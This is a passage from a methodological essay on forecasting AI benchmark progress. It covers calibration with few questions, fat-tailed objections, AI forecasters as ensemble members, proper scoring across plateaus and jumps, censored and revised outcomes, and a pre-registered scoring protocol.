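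Gneiting and Raftery had 16,015 forecasts, whereas the AI Digest survey had seven scored quantities. If a forecaster's errors on seven independent questions are normally distributed and exactly match the stated spread, the 95% interval for the true ratio of error to spread still runs from 0.66 to 2.0, so the stated spread could be half what it should be. With 200 questions, the interval would shrink to 0.91–1.11. Sorting the forecasts into groups by spread would require several times as many questions. So would checking the spread when errors have fat tails, because one jump can dominate the average.

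Because their data series were short, Farmer and Lafond pooled forecast errors from 53 technologies into one distribution, after rescaling each technology's errors by its volatility and the length of the forecast. AI forecasters could do the same with benchmarks, though results from different benchmarks would be far from independent.

With enough cases, a forecaster can correct the spread by formula. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes a "spread-adjusted" average that multiplies the width of each member forecast by a factor c. Setting c to 1 gives the ordinary average. Another method, from Ranjan and Gneiting, passes the combined probabilities through a flexible curve with two parameters. Seven cases are too few to estimate c with any confidence, so for now a forecaster has to choose it by judgment and should report how the result changes for different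 values of c.

### An objection to forecasting fat-tailed quantities

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that giving a single number for a fat-tailed quantity makes no sense. They wrote about deaths in pandemics, but part of their argument concerns exponential growth in general. If

X = X₀e^(rt)

then small errors in the growth rate r become large errors in X. METR's slowest and fastest doubling times differ by a factor of 2.2, but the forecasts for the end of 2026 differ by a factor of 5.6.

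In an extreme case, r itself follows an exponential distribution with rate λ. Setting X₀ and t to 1,

P(X > x) = P(r > ln x) = x^(−λ)

Taleb and colleagues simulate this with λ = ½, for which X has no finite mean. The average of past observations never converges, and a forecast of the average is meaningless.

The worked ensemble is much milder. Its mean is 68 hours and its median is 41, with two thirds of the probability below the mean. The mean is finite only because each member is assumed to be a normal curve in doublings.

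Taleb and colleagues don't think replacing the single number with a probability solves the problem. A forecaster may judge correctly that the horizon has a 22% chance of passing 100 hours and still have no idea how far past 100 it will go. They note that insurers use the expected size of a loss beyond a threshold. In the worked ensemble, the equivalent is the average horizon in the cases above 100 hours, which is about 178 hours. Taleb and colleagues also doubt full distributions, because past data rarely include the extremes that matter most.

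Taleb and his coauthors call forecasting tournaments that try to assess tail risks a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that superforecasting research was never meant to assess tail risks, and that people can improve probability estimates while also raising awareness of systemic risk. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply from Taleb's side, argues that the error in a probability can be small while the error in the quantity itself is infinite.

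The objection is weak for forecasts of AI benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100%. It is stronger for forecasts of time horizons and revenue, and strongest for forecasts of the harm that a capable system might do. A good record of forecasting whether a benchmark will pass 80% is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting that harm.

### Scenario sets

Policy reports often present a set of scenarios instead of one distribution. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of human-level AI to organise scenarios, and warn planners against optimising for a single date. They want agencies to prepare for short AI timelines the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

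They also want planners to name in advance the events that would make them revise their assumptions, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research. They suggest asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment policy, because officials can't work out what to do from a 20% chance of some event alone.

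A set of scenarios keeps an unlikely but serious possibility in view, whereas a median would hide it. But nobody can score scenarios that have no probabilities, and readers tend to assume that the middle one is the most likely. Giving each scenario a weight fixes both problems and turns the set into an ensemble. In the worked example, a planner could make one plan for the stall and one for each of the three trends, and could still use these plans without trusting the weights.

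### AI forecasters as members

AI systems now forecast well enough to consider as ensemble members. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The leading system, from Cassi AI, is itself an ensemble of models that search for recent information. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. But the superforecaster baseline still dates from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

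Results on scientific progress are much worse. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, the models were right only about half the time on events after their training data ended. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. When asked for a date, all six models gave dates that were too late on average, by 5 to 36 months depending on the model.

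Some of that lateness comes from how Wu and colleagues chose the events. All of them had happened by March 2026, so even a calibrated forecaster who gave some probability to later dates would have looked too late. Early reviews of the LEAP forecasts have the same problem. The models were also older than the best systems on ForecastBench and had no web search in the main results. Still, questions about whether and when an advance will happen are more like forecasts of AI jumps than many ForecastBench questions are, since those often concern economic and financial data.

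If all the models tend to predict dates that are too late, averaging them won't remove the error. Many language models were trained on much of the same text, and those with search use the same news and market prices as human forecasters. Until a backtest on AI benchmarks shows otherwise, ten AI forecasters together should probably get the weight of one or two members of the ensemble.

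## Scoring a set of forecasts that spans plateaus and jumps

A backtest of an ensemble or a contest between human forecasters usually covers many quarters in which little happens and a few in which a record jumps. The jumps and the people who predicted them get most of the attention afterwards, but grading forecasters only on the jumps can rank the worst ones highest.

### The forecaster's dilemma

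If a benchmark record jumps in 2 of 20 quarters, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a jump before every quarter gets an average Brier score of 0.09, and one who always gives 60% gets 0.34. Lower scores are better.

| | 2 jump quarters | 18 quiet quarters | All 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Always 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

If only the jumps are scored, the 60% forecaster looks five times better than the 10% forecaster, and someone who predicted a jump every quarter with certainty would get a perfect 0. None of these forecasters knew anything about when a jump would come. Over all 20 quarters, the 10% forecaster scores much better, because jumps happened in 10% of them.

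If forecasters know that people will check their forecasts only after an extreme event, they benefit from predicting one every time. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Giving the jumps extra weight causes a milder form of the problem. If a forecaster believes the chance of a jump is q, and the judge multiplies the Brier score in jump quarters by w, the forecaster's best report is

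wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With q at 10% and jumps counting ten times as much, that is 53%. The multiplied score is no longer proper.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes that follow a normal curve overall. The "perfect" forecaster knew part of what determined each outcome, the "unconditional" one knew only the overall curve, and the "extremist" took the perfect forecast and shifted it far upwards. The table gives their average CRPS, where lower is better.

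| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

They found a similar reversal in real forecasts of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model that let volatility change over time was the most accurate. When they scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation, a simpler model with constant volatility looked better. On those quarters, all four models even seemed, implausibly, to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

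The dilemma disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because a skilled forecaster then scores best on the extreme cases too, but AI jumps have not been that predictable.

Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome is a valid way to check calibration, but forecasters can exploit it in a contest. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that wants to know which of two systems better predicts heavy rain. If the agency counts only the hours for which either system forecast at least 20 mm, a team that sees its rival's forecast first can forecast 20 mm whenever it expects to win the comparison. If the agency counts only the hours for which the rival forecast that much, the rival can avoid the comparison by forecasting 19.9 mm.

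### Scoring every case, with weight on the upper end

The remedy is to score every case. A judge who cares most about high results can still emphasise them with the threshold-weighted CRPS:

∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, over z ≥ t

This is the ordinary CRPS without the thresholds below t, and it is still proper. In the opening section's example, a forecaster gave probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to a year-end record of 50%, 60% or 70%. Splitting the CRPS at t = 60 gives

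| Result | Part below 60 | Part from 60 up | Whole CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 70 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The forecaster receives a penalty of 0.9 in the upper part even when the result is 50, because they put 30% on 70. Anyone who always predicts a jump is therefore penalised in every quarter without one. In the simulation, a version that emphasised the highest 5% of the range gave the perfect forecaster 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

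Taggart shows that the judge can split the range at any number of points. Each part of the score is proper, and the parts add up to the whole score. For a single-number forecast, each part is the share of the error that lies in that region. If the forecast is 52 and the result is 70, then 10 of the 18 points of error lie above 60. Taggart splits the squared error in a similar way. In an artificial example, two forecasting systems have almost the same squared error overall, but one is clearly better at high values and the other at low ones.

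### What weighting cannot do

A weighted score may not identify the better forecaster of jumps any sooner than an unweighted one. Lerch and colleagues compared the two kinds of score using the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by its standard error. When the task was to tell a normal curve from a slightly fatter-tailed one, the test identified the right curve much more often with the unweighted log score than with weighted scores whose thresholds were far out in the tail.

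The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains much of this. If one of two distributions is true, the most powerful test between them adds up the differences in log score over all the data, so leaving out the ordinary cases discards evidence.

A simulation designed to favour the weighted scores used 100 outcomes and forecasts that differed only in the upper half of the range. Weighting helped when the true distribution had thin tails, but when it had fat tails, raising the threshold made the tests more likely to favour the forecast whose tails were too thin.

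Over a long plateau, few or no outcomes lie above a high threshold. A score weighted towards the upper tail then depends only on how much probability each person put there, and whoever put the least wins. If the true chance of a jump is 10% a quarter, 12% of 20-quarter records contain no jump, and in those records a person who says jumps are impossible gets a perfect score. Scoring only the jumps creates the opposite bias, because it favours people who always predict them.

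More data would not remove every limit. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that for any proper scoring rule, two distributions can have almost the same expected score even if their tails are completely different.

Suppose outcomes follow a normal curve, and a forecaster uses a mixture that puts 99.9% weight on that curve and 0.1% on the opening section's fat-tailed t curve. The mixture's density is at least 0.999 times the true density everywhere, so its log score is never worse than the true curve's by more than −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. But the chance of a result at least ten widths from the centre is about 1 in 800,000 under the mixture and less than 1 in 10²² under the normal curve.

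A good average score is therefore little evidence that a forecaster gave the right probability to an unprecedented jump. A judge has to assess that probability by the reasoning behind it.

### Percentages or log-odds

A judge also has to choose a scale. In the next example, the record can end the year at 80%, 90% or 97%. A cautious forecaster assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a bold one assigns them 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65. The record ends the year at 90%.

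| | Log score | CRPS, in points | CRPS, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −1.20 | 3.7 | 0.30 |
| Bold | −1.39 | 3.1 | 0.55 |

The bold forecaster has a better CRPS in percentage points but a worse one in log-odds. This is because 90% is closer to 97% than to 80% in percentage points, but closer to 80% in log-odds, where the gap is 0.8 compared with 1.3 for 97%.

The log score is the same in percentage points and log-odds because it uses only the probability of what happened. With continuous forecasts, switching scales changes everyone's score by the same amount, so the differences between forecasters stay the same. Near 90%, one unit of log-odds spans about 9 percentage points, so switching to log-odds multiplies every forecaster's density there by 9 and adds ln 9, or 2.2, to every log score.

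Computing the CRPS in log-odds is the same as weighting each threshold in the ordinary CRPS by 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the threshold score as a fraction. A threshold near 99% then counts about 25 times as much as one near 50%. Both versions are proper, so a judge can use percentage points if interested in how many tasks models will solve, or log-odds if interested in the pace of underlying ability. For time horizons, the counterpart of log-odds is the logarithm of the hours.

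A perfect score has infinite log-odds, which would make the CRPS infinite. A common fix is to add half a task to each of the solved and unsolved counts. On a 120-task benchmark, a perfect score then becomes 120.5 out of 121, with log-odds of 5.5.

### Censored outcomes

METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is a range instead of a single value. The judge can still apply the log score by taking the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the whole range. Lerch and colleagues describe a proper score of this kind, the censored likelihood score. It uses the forecast's density when the outcome falls in a region where the exact value matters, and otherwise uses the total probability the forecast gave to all values outside that region.

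The table applies the rule to two distributions for METR's 50% horizon at the end of 2026: Cotra's January forecast, treated as normal in log-hours, and the previous section's ensemble, whose weights were set with hindsight.

| If METR reported | Cotra's probability | Log score | Ensemble's probability | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 16 hours | 76% | −0.28 | 82% | −0.20 |
| At least 50 hours | 10% | −2.26 | 43% | −0.84 |

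A bound of 16 hours barely separates the two, because both considered it likely. A bound of 50 hours separates them clearly.

Treating a result of "at least 16" as exactly 16 penalises people who forecast higher values and may have been right. Dropping such results removes the highest ones from the record, which favours people who forecast low. When scoring with the CRPS, the judge can set the measurement limit in advance and leave out all thresholds above it for every forecast and outcome.

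The same method works for forecasts of dates. If an event hasn't happened yet, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave that it would take at least this long. Someone who gave a 30% chance that it would have happened by now gets ln 0.7, or −0.36. Scoring open forecasts this way avoids the bias that early reviews of the LEAP forecasts had.

### Revised and disputed results

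Statisticians revise GDP for years, so Lerch and colleagues followed earlier researchers and always scored GDP forecasts against the second published estimate. AI forecasters could adopt a similar rule, such as scoring against the figure shown on a named page 60 days after the deadline.

A new version of a benchmark is harder to handle because its scale may differ from the old one. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven models that METR measured on both its old and new task suites. Each doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A forecast of three doublings, or eightfold growth, on the old suite would therefore mean about twelvefold growth on the new one, with a range of 8 to 18 times across that interval. A judge should preferably have someone run new models on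 the old version, or else include that uncertainty when converting old forecasts to the new scale.

If a result is disputed, the judge can score the forecasts under each defensible answer and publish all the scores, as with GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses. If the contest needs a single score, people who haven't seen the forecasts should set the weights for averaging these scores. The rules should also define when a question is void, and those conditions must not depend on the size of the result. Such a rule would have prevented suspicion when the AI Digest organisers changed their minds about the weapons ratings question.

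Costa argues more broadly that public data on frontier AI are too thin and too dependent on a few sources for many of the forecasts people build on them. The paper began as an attempt to forecast capabilities from training computation and became an audit when the records didn't fit together. It covers 62 models and evidence up to 12 August 2026. It is a preprint by a single author, so its claims need checking.

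METR supplied 52 of the 71 measurements, or 73%, and Costa calculates that this is equivalent to having only 1.85 equally large sources. But those 52 appear to be 26 models counted twice, once at the 50% success rate and once at the 80% rate. Counting each model once lowers METR's share to 58% and raises the equivalent number of sources to about 2.9, so the data are still concentrated, but less so.

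The claim that 76% of the measurements (54 of 71) were "laboratory releases" is misleading. Only 19 of the 71 came from anyone other than METR, an independent evaluator, so METR must have made at least 35 of the 54. The figure therefore doesn't show that developers graded most of their own models.

Costa also found only seven models with both a time horizon and a published estimate of training computation. This seriously hinders forecasting horizons from computation, but it doesn't affect forecasts that extend a trend over time, as most in the earlier sections do. Costa calls the 62 models a selected sample, not a census, so the percentages don't describe the field as a whole.

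Evidence about how scales change between benchmark versions is limited. A link based on six or seven models can reliably detect only slope differences of around 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 models. For six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in log-odds and 1.31 in percentages, so whether the scale appeared to have changed depended on the units.

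### Simple baselines

A CRPS of 5 points might be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another. It is easier to interpret when compared with the CRPS of a simple rule, such as forecasting no change or forecasting that the record will keep rising at last year's average pace.

The invented series from the opening section ran 20, 22, 24, 24, 24, 25, 39, 41, 49, 57, 65. Both rules can forecast each of the last six values one quarter ahead.

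| Value to forecast | 25 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 57 | 65 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of "no change" | 1 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Error of last year's trend | 0 | 13.3 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 3.4 |

The trend rule has half the error of the "no change" rule, and nearly all of its advantage comes after the pace changed. Neither rule predicted the jump. A forecaster with an average error of 5 would do better than "no change" but worse than the trend rule, so a judge should always report both comparisons, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for its 2022 tournament.

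The rules also need a spread, or they will be too easy to beat under the CRPS and impossible to score under the log score. A judge can estimate the spread from each rule's past errors.

Forecasts are often summarized with a skill score, 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score). In the 20-quarter example, a baseline that always calls a jump impossible has a Brier score of 0.10. The 10% forecaster's 0.09 is a 10% improvement, so knowing how often jumps happen improves the score only slightly. A forecaster who gave 40% before the two jumps and 5% before the other quarters would score 0.038, a 62% improvement. That would be evidence of foresight, though with only two jumps it could still be luck.

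### Why a hundred questions can count as few

Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions, covering five benchmarks in each of 20 quarters, and one of them scores better on 70. If the questions were independent, we would expect each of two equally skilled forecasters to score better on 50, with a standard error of 5, so 70 would be overwhelming evidence of a difference in skill.

But a single strong model can raise scores on all five benchmarks in the same quarter, so the questions are not independent. Under the formula used for the AI Digest intervals, if any two questions have a correlation of only 0.1, 100 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones. The standard error rises to more than 16 questions, so a lead of 20 is no longer unusual.

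A practical solution is to average the score differences within each quarter and treat the 20 averages as the data. Long-horizon forecasts need more care because they overlap. A forecast made in March for the following March shares nine months of events with one made in June for the following June. For forecasts four quarters ahead, Lerch and colleagues therefore allow for correlation between score differences up to three quarters apart.

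Following the same benchmarks for more years helps much more than adding new ones.

### Does the better forecaster change over time?

An average can also hide a change of leader. One forecaster might do better on plateaus and another after jumps, with the differences cancelling out. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, propose two tests for this. The fluctuation test calculates the average score difference over a moving window of k periods and divides it by its standard error:

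√k × (average difference in the window) / σ

where σ measures the long-run variability of the differences. If the largest value, ignoring its sign, exceeds a critical value, the two forecasters were not equally good throughout. The one-time reversal test looks for a single date at which their relative performance changed. Giacomini and Rossi applied their tests to economic models of exchange rates, comparing them with a random walk, the equivalent of "no change".

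These tests suit gradual changes better than sudden ones. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, show that the Diebold–Mariano test can fail completely when two forecasters differ only during a brief shock, and that the fluctuation test has a similar problem. Suppose two forecasters have identical scores in 19 of 20 quarters and differ by Δ in the other. The average difference is Δ/20 and the standard deviation is Δ√19/20, so the test statistic is

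√20 × (Δ/20) / (Δ√19/20) = 1.03

This is far below the usual critical value of about 2, and a larger Δ doesn't change that, because the shock raises the average and the standard error together. A single result like Minerva's on MATH could separate two forecasters' scores by a very large margin without making the difference statistically significant.

The fluctuation test becomes unreliable when each window covers only a tenth of a small sample, so short windows don't solve the problem. *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (2023) does use windows that short, but they contain five to eight observations each. With 20 quarters of AI forecasts, each window would cover only two quarters. Other methods drop the fixed window. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, look for breaks in the average score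 difference, and *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) searches over intervals of unknown length. All of these methods still need more data than is available for AI forecasts.

Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving brief, very unstable periods out of the main comparison. In their example, professional forecasts of American GDP were significantly better than a forecast of no growth only when the comparison excluded the Covid period. Lerch and colleagues instead advise using every case.

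Excluding Covid makes sense for learning which forecaster is better in normal times. But in AI, the jumps are a large part of what people want forecast, and a judge who decides afterwards which quarters were abnormal can change the winner. The score over all quarters should therefore come first, with the score excluding jumps as a supplement.

Iacone and colleagues also adapt earlier work into an S test, which examines a shock separately when its date is known. The test checks whether the score difference in that period is unusual compared with the differences in all the others. With 18 quiet quarters for comparison, a jump quarter would have the most unusual difference about one time in 19 by chance, so even the clearest possible result is only modest evidence.

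### A protocol

Before the first outcome is known, the organisers should publish the following.

1. The exact questions, including the benchmark version, the harness, the spending limit, the deadline, the page that settles the result and which published figure counts.
2. The main score and its scale, the threshold for any weighted score, and how much each benchmark counts. The threshold could be the trend baseline's 90th percentile for each quarter.
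3. The rules for bounds, revisions, retired benchmarks and disputes, and the name of whoever decides.
4. The baselines, as full distributions, along with the code that produces them.
5. The groups of questions that are likely to move together, so that nobody can count them as independent later.
6. The rule for calling a quarter turbulent, using only information available before it starts. For instance, a quarter could qualify if the record's gain in the previous quarter was more than twice its average over the past two years.

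Afterwards, the organisers should report each forecaster's score over all the questions, how it compares with both baselines, and how many separate quarters and major releases it covers. They can then report separately on the quarters classified as turbulent under the rule set in advance. This is safe because the classification didn't depend on the outcomes.

Such a rule will miss jumps that come without warning, including the first one after a plateau, and readers will still want to know how everyone did on those. The organisers can show this by splitting each forecaster's total score into contributions from jumps and from quiet quarters, instead of publishing separate averages. In the 20-quarter example, the two jumps contribute 0.081 to the 10% forecaster's Brier score and the quiet quarters 0.009, for a total of 0.090. For the 60% forecaster, the figures are 0.016 and 0.324, for a total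 of 0.340. The 60% forecaster therefore did better by 0.065 on the jumps but worse by 0.315 in the quiet quarters.

A graph of the running difference between two forecasters' scores shows the same thing over time, without anyone having to choose periods. The organisers should also recalculate the ranking without the most influential quarter and, if the order changes, say so next to the main result.
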